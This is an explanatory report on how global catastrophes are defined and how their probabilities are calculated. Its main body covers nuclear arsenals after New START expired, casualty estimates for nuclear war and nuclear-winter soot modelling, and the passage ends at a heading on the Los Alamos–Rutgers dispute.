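# Nuclear war, biological catastrophe and climate change as threats to civilisation: how large each could be, and whether humanity would recover

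## What counts as a global catastrophe, and how the chances are expressed

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm to people in most of the world. Nuclear war, pandemics and extreme climate change are three of the main candidates. A nuclear war could kill millions of people within hours, a pandemic takes months to circle the globe, and warming builds up over decades. Pandemics can arise naturally, and people might also cause one by accident or on purpose.

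Research on global catastrophes is young. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, traces it partly to the first nuclear weapons and the scientists' warnings that followed. The field's two main terms came much later, "existential risk" in 2002 and "global catastrophic risk" in 2008. Researchers published about ten documents using these terms in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. They do not share one definition, so a 5% chance of "global catastrophe" could refer to 10 million deaths in one paper and 2 billion in another.

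### Where authors and laws draw the line

Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book that brought the term into common use, concedes on its first page that "global catastrophic risk" "lacks a sharp definition". Bostrom and Cirkovic considered a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage too small to qualify, and one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage large enough. They deliberately left the range in between vague.

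Later writers turned the upper marker into a cut-off. RAND (2024), the research organisation that wrote the US government's first assessment of these risks, pointed out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both would count as global catastrophes, which nobody intends. The cut-off is implicitly meant for new and sudden events, so it fits slow harm, such as that from climate change, rather badly. RAND still used the number, alongside other measures such as the stability of governments.

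Other definitions use a share of the population. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) sets the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, or damage on a similar scale, which no one alive today has experienced. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets it at 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and calls a 10% loss "global decimation". It uses 10% to mark a loss with some precedent and 25% to mark one with none, but acknowledges that both lines are partly arbitrary. With about 8.3 billion people alive, 10% is some 830 million deaths, roughly eighty times the figure in Bostrom and Cirkovic.

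The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk, without a numerical threshold, as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war and sudden, severe changes to the climate. The definition is now in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, whose *Report required* section requires a new report every ten years with separate expert estimates of likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years.

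Congress reserved the phrase "existential risk" for outcomes that end in human extinction, but philosophers had already used it more broadly. *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced the term, included anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. It excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguished three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse that survivors can never undo, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation continues in a terrible form.

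*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains the reason for the wider sense. If a nuclear war or pandemic left a small population living at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returned, or if extreme warming permanently cut the number of people the Earth can feed, humanity would survive, but the loss could rival extinction. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. The subsistence case would meet that definition but not the American legal one, so two estimates of "existential risk" may cover different outcomes.

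The word "permanent" is also hard to apply, because nobody living through a collapse could be certain that it was final. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, raises this problem with Ord's definition, which refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Read literally, the definition would exclude any event that left even a minute chance of eventual success. Baum's example is 20 °C of warming, which would not count because people might survive the heat on some coasts and high ground. Greaves avoids the problem by measuring the loss in expected value, which means weighting the value of each possible future by its probability and calculating how far the event lowers the total. Greaves also suggests that "potential", properly understood, means the same thing. If so, Baum's objection applies more to Ord's wording than to the idea behind it.

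### Collapse and recovery

A society can suffer mass death without collapsing. RAND defines civilisation collapse as a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with large-scale death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. Kemp and colleagues add that the loss must last. The climate ethics article *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* separates the quantity that falls from the threshold below which a society can no longer provide food, housing and security. People may therefore agree on how far industrial output would drop after a war but disagree on whether the remainder could keep a country running.

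Collapse here means a rapid, lasting loss of population, government, industry and trade across a large area. "Global collapse" means that this happens nearly everywhere. RAND treats it as both a possible result of a catastrophe and a route to extinction, since the survivors might be unable to withstand the next hazard, or might still have access to nuclear materials and pathogens.

Recovery means that population, industry and institutions return to roughly their earlier level, though not necessarily with the same states or companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats collapse from any cause as a loss of capacities, and argues that societies need to regain only those that a viable future requires. It also allows for recovery after generations or even centuries. A collapse that ended in recovery after 300 years would be among the worst global catastrophes, but not an existential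 one.

### A ladder of scale

The numbers in this subject soon become too large to picture. The ladder below sets one event or scenario beside each size.

| Deaths | Share of people alive today | Event or scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001% | Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 (about 230,000) |
| 1 million | 0.01% | Irish famine of the 1840s (about 1 million) |
| 10 million | 0.1% | COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 (about 15 million deaths above the normal number) |
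| 100 million | 1% | Second World War (70 to 85 million) |
| 830 million | 10% | No event in absolute numbers; the Black Death may have come near this share |
| 2 billion | 25% | Worst modelled famine after a war between India and Pakistan |
| 5 billion | 60% | Modelled famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia |
| Everyone | 100% | No human precedent; the asteroid strike 66 million years ago ended the dinosaurs, apart from birds |

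The figures in the two famine rows come from models, and scientists dispute how much smoke such wars would produce. Losses on the scale of every row above them have happened, at least as a share of the population.

Comparisons between catastrophes depend on whether they use the number of deaths or the share of the population killed. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a RAND passage describing 2 billion deaths as effectively ten times the 1918 influenza pandemic. That holds for the share, since the influenza killed perhaps 50 million of 1.8 billion people, a little under 3%. The number of deaths would be about forty times as high. "Extinction" is also ambiguous, because some researchers use the term when fewer than 5,000 people remain.

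### From an event to a permanent loss

Four questions separate a bad event from an existential catastrophe, and each has its own probability:

chance of a permanent loss = (chance that the event happens) × (chance that it reaches a given size) × (chance that an event of this size brings collapse) × (chance that recovery fails)

Every term after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that an event has a 20% chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a 10% chance of killing a billion people. Such a loss has a 30% chance of causing global collapse, after which humanity has a 10% chance of never recovering. Multiplying these gives a 0.06% chance, or about 1 in 1,700, that all four happen. Someone who quoted only the final term could truthfully report a 10% chance that humanity never recovers, but readers who missed the condition would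 overestimate the risk by a factor of more than 150.

A full calculation repeats the middle steps for each size the event could reach and adds the results. Suppose the same event also has a 1% chance of killing 5 billion people, with a 90% chance of collapse if it does. This larger version is a tenth as likely as the smaller one but accounts for almost a quarter of the total risk of collapse.

Multiplying the four guesses also multiplies their errors. If each could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 81 times too high or too low. History and physical models provide some evidence for the first two terms, but there is very little for the last two, because no modern global civilisation has ever collapsed.

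The chain follows one hazard at a time, but hazards interact, and more data would not fix this weakness. Kemp and colleagues warn that climate change could undermine humanity's ability to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. They call this a latent risk, one that lies dormant until conditions change. The chance that recovery fails after a war in 2030 may therefore differ from the chance after the same war in 2090. Jehn and colleagues report a broader criticism, that early work in the field concentrated on hazards and neglected people's exposure, vulnerability and responses. The chain can include these factors, but only if whoever estimates the second and third terms considers food stocks and governments as well as warheads and viruses.

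### Yearly and century chances

Some authors give the chance of an event in any one year and others the chance over a century, and readers cannot compare the two directly. Adding up the years is the natural shortcut, but it overstates the result, since it counts centuries with two events twice. The correct method starts from the chance that nothing happens. If the annual probability is p, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

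1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the chance of a year without one is 0.997. The chance of a century without one is 0.997^100, or about 0.74, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one event. Adding the annual probabilities would give 30%. The difference is negligible when the annual probability is very small, but at 2% a year, addition gives an impossible 200% over a century.

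| Annual probability | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.3% | 8.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 45% | 87% |

The formula assumes that the annual rate stays constant and that each year's outcome is independent of the last. Neither assumption is safe over a century. If the rate were 0.3% for fifty years and then fell to 0.1%, the chance over the century would be 18% instead of 26%. A constant rate makes little sense for warming, because the hazard grows as carbon dioxide accumulates.

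Converting an annual chance into a chance per century also doesn't make the original estimate more reliable. In 2016 a group of Oxford researchers published a 9.5% chance of human extinction within a century, which is what 0.1% a year comes to, as the table shows. But the 0.1% was an assumption that economists had made for modelling, not a measurement. *What is the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years?* (Cook, 2016) describes how a mathematician's criticism forced the researchers to qualify the figure within days.

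### Averages, and events that have never happened

Risk analysts commonly multiply the size of a harm by its probability to get the average loss to expect. A hazard that kills a million people every century has the same average as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of killing a billion. But the second hazard kills nobody in 999 centuries out of 1,000, so anyone judging it by experience would call it harmless. Statisticians say a risk has a fat tail when such extreme outcomes are much likelier than a bell curve would suggest, and the economist Martin Weitzman made this idea central to the argument about extreme warming.

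The average also hides the risk of collapse. A society can absorb a million deaths a century indefinitely, but a billion at once might cause it to collapse. If it never recovered, there would be no later centuries of good years to make up for the bad one.

Baum argues, against many people's intuition, that uncertainty about how bad a hazard could be is a reason to take it more seriously, at least until research narrows the range of possible outcomes. If two hazards have the same expected severity, well below the threshold for global catastrophe, the one with the wider range of outcomes is more likely to cross that threshold. This does not mean that the chance of crossing is large, and Baum accepts that some probabilities are too small to matter for policy.

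Counts, where they exist, are the best basis for estimating a probability. Bostrom and Cirkovic give asteroid impacts as the model case, because craters record past impacts and telescopes find the objects still in orbit. If impacts of a given size have happened once every thousand years on average, 0.1% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of one next year. By contrast, they saw no rigorous way to assign a probability to a serious biological attack by terrorists in the following decade.

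A clean record carries some information, though less than people tend to think. Suppose a type of event has not occurred in 80 years. If its true rate were 5% a year, the chance of 80 years without an event would be under 2%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance is 45%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. The record is consistent with both of these lower rates, but they imply very different chances of at least one event over the next century, 63% and 9.5%. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because only survivors can look back, and they will always find that it has not happened.

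When the chance of a catastrophe cannot be worked out by counting past events, estimates rely on physical models, analogies with smaller events and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic defended using these methods, arguing that a study limited to countable risks would leave out many of the largest.

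## Today's nuclear arsenals and the immediate damage of a war

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most keep the details secret. The standard public count comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimated the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The estimate draws on official statements, observations of each country's forces and the amount of bomb material each has probably produced.

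### How many warheads exist

About 2,440 of the 12,187 warheads were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The other 9,745 were in military stockpiles and could be used by armed forces, though some would first need preparation. Of these, 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

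| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | – | 60 |
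| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The totals are less exact than they look. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia's stockpile was about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda thought 4,400 more likely, a difference larger than India's arsenal.

The world total fell by 54 warheads in a year because the United States and Russia were still dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by 131, but 91 of those appear in Russia's figure, largely because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate of its shorter-range weapons. China, India and North Korea together added about 40, which is clearer evidence of growth. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the world total will soon start to rise, because dismantlement is slowing and deployment is speeding up.

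China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. Its stockpile grew from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025, and it has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US Department of Defense believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and has projected that it could have 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would require much faster growth than in 2025, since adding 20 a year would bring the total to only about 700. Even 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of the Russian or the American stockpile.

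All these numbers are far below Cold War levels. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 39,000 in the 1980s, according to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress requested from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body. *Extinction of the human species* gives a combined global peak of more than 70,000. The world now has less than a fifth as many warheads as it had at that peak, and most of the famous predictions about nuclear war date from the years when arsenals were much larger.

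### The end of New START

Treaties between Washington and Moscow brought about much of that reduction. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (roughly, the long-range ones) on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The counts in the table exceed 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, no matter how many it could carry, and did not cover shorter-range weapons.

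Under the treaty, the two sides also exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and check, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the American newspaper The Republic reported. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. American officials thought that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit for parts of 2024, but found no large breach.

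In February 2026 the legal cap expired, and with it any obligation to restart the checks. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits US or Russian strategic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how far the two countries could expand their deployed forces. The United States could put up to 400 more warheads on its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 more on its submarines, and it has up to 800 weapons available for bombers. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, plus hundreds for bombers. Loading everything to the maximum would nearly double both deployed forces, though the Federation considers that highly unlikely. Most of the added warheads would come out of storage, so deployments could rise sharply while total stockpiles barely changed.

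No replacement is in sight. Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year without verification, and President Trump called it a good idea but apparently never replied formally before the deadline. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no arms-control talks. China has always refused three-way reductions, saying its arsenal is much smaller.

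### What one explosion does to a city

A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere releases about 35% of its energy as heat, 50% as a shock wave and 15% as nuclear radiation. The heat arrives first, burning exposed skin and igniting paper, fabric and dry wood up to many kilometres away, although a hill or a solid wall will block it. The shock wave, a sudden jump in air pressure, then brings down buildings and throws debris. It may blow out some of the first fires, but it starts others in the wreckage. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air pulls in wind from every side.

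The only measurements of nuclear damage to real cities come from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the United States bombed in August 1945 with weapons of about 15 and 21 kilotons respectively (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). After Japan's surrender, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to both cities and found about 12 square kilometres destroyed in Hiroshima and fewer than 5 in Nagasaki. The stronger bomb did less damage because hills sheltered much of Nagasaki, whereas Hiroshima lay on a flat river delta and a firestorm consumed its centre. Estimates extrapolated from only one of these cities could therefore be misleading.

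*The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* puts the immediate and short-term deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki at more than 200,000. About 140,000 of these were in Hiroshima by the end of 1945, some 40% of the people in the city. The Bombing Survey attributed 20 to 30% of the deaths to burns from the flash, 15 to 20% to radiation sickness and the rest to other injuries. These proportions are rough because many victims had several injuries that could have killed them. Radiation sickness took weeks to kill, and people who had seemed unhurt died of it in September. Few victims could get treatment, because the explosion had killed or injured more than 90% of Hiroshima's doctors.

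Later deaths are harder to attribute. *The impacts of war* mentions tens of thousands of eventual cases of cancer and other disease. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which has followed survivors for decades, attributed only about 850 solid cancers to radiation among roughly 105,000 people up to 1998. This count leaves out leukaemia and some survivors, but it deserves more weight as a guide to the cancer risk because it rests on estimates of each person's dose. On either figure, the early deaths far outnumbered the later fatal cancers.

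Fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion carries upward and that later falls back to earth. The larger particles land within about a day, mostly downwind, while finer ones can stay up for much longer and spread around the world. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a poor guide to fallout, because both bombs exploded too high to draw up much soil. An American test in the Pacific in 1954, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, is a better guide to the worst case. It contaminated some 18,000 square kilometres of ocean and islands, sickened islanders more than 100 kilometres away and fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

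The dose rate from fallout also drops quickly, by about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. After two days it is around 1% of its one-hour level, and after two weeks around 0.1%. People who stay deep inside a large building or in a basement for the first days therefore avoid most of the dose. One of the main unknowns in any estimate of fallout deaths is how many people would have such shelter and enough water to stay there.

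### Four sizes of war

The National Academies committee proposed four sizes of war for researchers to use as common starting points.

| Warheads exploded | Kind of war | How the committee arrived at the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | United States and Russia | About half of the long-range warheads each side deployed under New START, plus 500 shorter-range ones |
| 400 | United States and China | About half of China's arsenal, then put at 500, and a matching American response |
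| 150 | India and Pakistan | About half of their combined 330 or so |
| 1 | A single warhead as a show of resolve | Not a share of any arsenal |

The committee gave no probabilities and warned that the real number could be more than double these figures or less than half. Its arithmetic is also inexact, since half of 500 warheads on each side would make 500 explosions, not 400. The committee did not include a war among the United States, Russia and China together.

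Some earlier studies had assumed that countries would fire all their warheads. The National Academies committee judged it more likely that they would use about half, as its predecessors in 1975 and 1985 had. Some warheads would be in reserve or on submarines and aircraft under repair, enemy strikes would destroy others before launch, and some would fail or be stopped by defences. The committee also concluded that a government would want to keep some back against third countries. The fighting might also stop before either side ran out. The 1985 committee thought its assumption of one-half should be right to within a factor of two. Half of the arsenals at the time meant 25,100 explosions.

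The committee's 2,000 explosions are about half the number of warheads the two countries now deploy, but a quarter of the 8,100 in their stockpiles. Half the stockpiles would be about 4,000 warheads, and using that many would first take weeks or months of bringing weapons out of storage. A war that began suddenly would probably be closer to 2,000 explosions, and one that followed a long crisis could be much larger.

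### Estimates of prompt deaths

Prompt deaths are those from blast, heat, fire and early radiation in the first days and weeks. For India and Pakistan, the most detailed published estimate is by Toon and colleagues (2019), who assumed 250 explosions, more than the 150 assumed by the National Academies. They calculated 50 million deaths if the warheads were as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and 125 million if they were about seven times as powerful. Xia and colleagues (2022), the source of the famine figures in the ladder of scale, estimated 27 million direct deaths in a smaller war with 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions.

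Estimates for the United States and Russia differ even more. Xia and colleagues assumed 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each and estimated 360 million direct deaths, including people in other countries drawn into the war. The two countries now deploy fewer warheads than that, so the scenario assumes they would also use much of what they keep in storage. In 2019, Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security simulated an escalating war and estimated 34 million dead and 57 million injured. The simulation covered only a few hours and left out fallout. Many of the injured would die because medical care would be overwhelmed, as it was in Hiroshima after a single bomb, so 34 million is a minimum for that scenario.

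| War | Assumed explosions | Prompt deaths | Share of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller (Xia and colleagues) | 100 | 27 million | 0.3% |
| India and Pakistan, larger (Toon and colleagues) | 250 | 50–125 million | 0.6–1.5% |
| United States and Russia, first hours (Princeton) | Escalating exchange | 34 million | 0.4% |
| United States and Russia, largest (Xia and colleagues) | 4,400 | 360 million | 4% |

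The number of warheads explains only part of the difference between these estimates. Toon and colleagues and Xia and colleagues assumed attacks on cities, while the National Academies committee placed most of its explosions outside them. A war like the committee's could kill far fewer people per warhead, though nobody can know in advance whether governments would mostly avoid cities. Even a small number of warheads could kill millions if they hit cities. *Nuclear Weapons 60 Years On* (2005) reports a calculation by a physicians' organisation that nearly 7 million Americans would die immediately if a single Russian submarine launched its weapons by accident.

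Official calculations are not obviously better. The National Academies found that the Pentagon's models cover blast and some fallout but not the broader, longer-term effects, according to *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026). A chapter from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory concludes that analysts have tended to underestimate the physical consequences, and that a full assessment will not be possible for the foreseeable future. A United Nations expert panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

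### Why most of humanity would survive the explosions

The largest of these estimates is less than half the loss of 10% of humanity that some authors require for a global catastrophe. The estimates are this low because prompt effects are local and the countries at war contain a limited share of the world's people. The United States and Russia together have about 6%. If everyone in Russia and all 32 NATO countries died, a higher toll than any estimate, about 87% of humanity would still be alive. India and Pakistan have a larger share, about a fifth, but much smaller arsenals.

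Fallout from the largest war that the National Academies considered would kill large numbers of people downwind and cause many cancers far from the fighting, but the dose in distant countries would be far too low to kill most of their people. Between 1945 and 1980 governments exploded about 440 megatons in the atmosphere, and at its peak in 1963 the resulting fallout added only around 5% to the natural radiation that an average person received. The war would release roughly twice that energy, within days instead of decades and much closer to where people live.

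The Cold War arsenals did not threaten to kill everyone directly either. In 1984 the World Health Organization estimated that a war using 10,000 megatons would kill more than a billion people, over a fifth of the world's population at the time. *Extinction of the human species* likewise judges it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause extinction directly. Billions of people outside the war zone would be in danger afterwards, from smoke that could dim the sun and ruin harvests, and from the loss of the power, fuel and trade they depend on.

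## Smoke from burning cities and the cooling that could follow

If enough smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, it would block sunlight for years and leave the ground colder, darker and drier, a condition called nuclear winter. American and Soviet scientists first described it in the early 1980s. Few researchers dispute that a large amount of smoke at that height would cool the planet, but researchers disagree about how much smoke a war would put there.

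Most modern studies start from one of two amounts of soot, the black carbon in smoke that absorbs sunlight. The smaller is 5 teragrams (Tg), or 5 million tonnes, and represents a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions. The larger, 150 Tg, represents a war between the United States and Russia with thousands of explosions. Modellers usually start the simulation with the soot already high in the atmosphere, so their results describe what would happen if it got there.

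### From fire to the upper atmosphere

A firestorm can send smoke especially high because it forms a single tall column of rising air and burns nearly everything beneath it. Records of wartime fires suggest that a firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, about half the buildings alight at once, and light winds. Hiroshima had roughly the minimum amount of fuel, and Hamburg, which burned in 1943, had about four times as much. Wind may instead drive a moving front of flame, as it did in Tokyo. Many climate studies assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, but the National Academies committee considers this unlikely. Modern cities contain different materials from those of the 1940s, and nobody knows how well the rubble of a flattened city would burn.

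How long smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes most smoke within a week or so. The stratosphere above it begins about 7 km up near the poles and as high as 20 km near the equator. It has almost no rain, so smoke can stay there for years. Damp air helps a plume rise, because condensing water vapour releases heat that can lift the smoke several kilometres further. Strong wind mixes in cooler air, which limits the plume's height. The smoke from Hamburg reached an estimated 9 to 12 km, around the lower edge of the stratosphere at that latitude.

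Soot can also make smoke rise by absorbing sunlight and warming the air around it, so smoke that stops just below the stratosphere may still drift into it. After the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, satellites recorded smoke climbing from 14 to 30 km between January and March. Smoke from a burning city should absorb more sunlight and rise further, because more of it would be black carbon. Only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke was black carbon. Forest fires emit about fourteen times as much organic carbon as black carbon, while burning buildings emit about four times as much black carbon as organic carbon.

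Once in the stratosphere, smoke from a war in the Northern Hemisphere would circle that hemisphere within months. It would take two to three years to spread evenly over both hemispheres, so countries in the south would feel the main effects later.

### Five factors that set the amount of soot

Researchers estimate the soot from a war by multiplying:

soot that stays aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that escapes rain

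The table applies this to 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions, with a lower and a higher published value for each factor.

| Factor | Lower value | Higher value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned per explosion | 2.9 km² (Nagasaki) | 11.7 km² (Hiroshima) | 4 |
| Fuel per square metre of ground | 14 kg (low estimate for whole US cities) | 40 kg (US assessment of 1985) | 2.9 |
| Share of the fuel that burns | 50% (moving fire) | 100% (firestorm) | 2 |
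| Soot per kilogram of fuel burned | 7.7 g (building fires) | 20 g (Toon and colleagues, 2019) | 2.6 |
| Share of the soot that escapes rain | 67% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Soot that stays aloft | 0.01 Tg | 0.75 Tg | about 70 |

The two totals differ about seventyfold, though no single factor differs more than fourfold. For small amounts, the National Academies committee suggests a rule of thumb of 0.27 °C of peak global cooling per teragram. By that rule, the higher total would cool the planet by about 0.2 °C, and the cooling from the lower total would be too small to detect.

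Even the higher total is far below 5 Tg. With the other higher values unchanged, 100 such fires would need about 270 kg of fuel per square metre to leave 5 Tg aloft, more than Hamburg had. Some older estimates for American city centres are that high, but whole American cities average 14 to 21 kg. Toon and colleagues estimated fuel from population, at about 11 tonnes per person, which gives crowded districts very high values. A later study of Washington, DC found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use. For 100 explosions of this size, 5 Tg therefore looks like a high estimate that assumes attacks on very crowded districts. More explosions or more powerful warheads would make 5 Tg easier to reach.

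Some simplifications may understate the danger. Most studies, for example, leave out organic carbon, which also blocks sunlight. When Wagman and colleagues (2020) added 15 Tg of organic particles to 5 Tg of soot, the loss of sunlight in the first year grew by about three quarters.

The range of soot estimates for a war between the great powers is just as hard to narrow. In 1990 Turco and colleagues, who had helped originate the idea of nuclear winter, estimated that a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc would produce between 20 and 290 Tg of soot.

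### Cooling, lost rain and lost ozone

If the soot did reach the stratosphere, the physics of what would happen next is fairly well established. Less sunlight would reach the ground, and the land would begin to cool within weeks. The sea would cool far more slowly, because its upper layer holds about seventy times as much heat as the soil. Global cooling would therefore be greatest two to four years after the war, after much of the soot had gone. Spreading snow and sea ice would reflect more sunlight and deepen the cold.

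The National Academies committee fitted curves to the published simulations. The table combines those curves with the ozone results of Bardeen and colleagues (2021) and gives the losses of sunlight and rain as shares of today's global averages.

| Modelled effect | 5 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cooling, global average | about 1.4 °C | about 8 to 10 °C |
| Sunlight reaching the ground in the second year | down about 5% | down about 60% |
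| Rain and snow | down 5 to 7% | down by more than half |
| Ozone layer, global average | down by up to 25% | down by up to 75% |

Once smoke is thick enough to block most of the sunlight, adding more dims the surface only slightly further, so thirty times as much soot causes only about six or seven times as much cooling.

Averages also understate the cooling on land far from the sea, where it would be greatest. In the 5 Tg case, much of the ocean surface cools by 0.5 to 1 °C, while land between 30 and 60 degrees north cools by 1.5 to 5 °C in summer and 2 to 8 °C in winter. That band includes much of the world's best farmland.

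Robock, Oman and Stenchikov found in 2007 that 150 Tg of soot would make the world 7 to 8 °C colder for several years and still about 4 °C colder after a decade. At the depth of the last ice age, the planet was some 5 or 6 °C colder than in recent centuries. Coupe and colleagues repeated the case in 2019 with a more detailed model. The soot cleared faster in their simulation, but the early cooling was greater, and summer temperatures fell below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. A university news release by Barncard reports a fall of 13 °F (about 7 °C) within a month after either a US–Russian or an Indian–Pakistani war, but only the US–Russian war could plausibly cause such a fall.

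Rainfall would decrease because a colder surface evaporates less water. The ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light, would thin because hot soot speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Smoke would block some of the extra ultraviolet light at first. In the 150 Tg simulation, ultraviolet light at the ground exceeds normal levels by 10 to 20% about eight years after the war and stays high for around four years.

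Ozone loss is less certain than cooling. Reactions on organic particles in the Australian smoke destroyed 3 to 5% of the ozone over the southern mid-latitudes, and no simulation of nuclear war had included these reactions. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) report in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* that a small war in the tropics could destroy more ozone than a large one farther north.

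A different model gives broadly similar cooling for 5 Tg. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar et al., 2026) used a British climate model to simulate a war on the Ukraine–Russia border. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, Russia by about 5 °C and the United States by about 4 °C. Rain and snow decreased by about 40% across the farmland of the middle latitudes, the tropical rain belt moved south, and the climate took around six years to recover.

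These results depend on 5 Tg of soot reaching the stratosphere, and the case for that amount is weaker than the climate modelling. The supplement to *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* estimates between 1.4 and 7.1 Tg, assuming that 4% of the burned fuel becomes soot. That is twice the rate Toon and colleagues used and five times the rate for building fires. At the building-fire rate, the range would be about 0.3 to 1.4 Tg. The estimate also assumes that the explosions would set fire to 30 to 70% of the urban fuel in the region. Yet the supplement's fallout calculation spaces the 100 explosions evenly across the border zone, where most would miss the cities.

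### How long the smoke would stay

Models agree less on how fast the smoke would clear. Scientists measure this by the time the soot takes to fall to 37% of its starting amount. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated 8.7 years for the 5 Tg case, while earlier models had given 4 to 6.5 years. The model Wagman and colleagues used gave two to three years. If the figure is 8.7 years, more than half the soot would still be aloft five years after the war, compared with about 14% if it is two and a half years.

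In a Canadian climate model, much of the soot cleared even faster. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated injections of 12 to 24 Tg of soot. More than two thirds of it stayed below about 15 km and disappeared within a year. The world still cooled in the longer run, but in the 12 Tg case it was slightly warmer than normal in the first summer.

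Robock, who refereed *Unexpected land-surface warming*, objected that Cheung and colleagues had not explained the warming or the short lifetime of the soot. A second referee pointed out that three of the four cases used only three runs each. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that their model represents the stratosphere coarsely. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the smoke would clear quickly, though it does show how much could depend on the choice of model.

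Few groups have done this work, and many later studies reuse the same simulations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, takes its 5 and 150 Tg cases from earlier model runs. Agreement among many papers may therefore reflect only a few independent results.

### The dispute between Los Alamos and Rutgers

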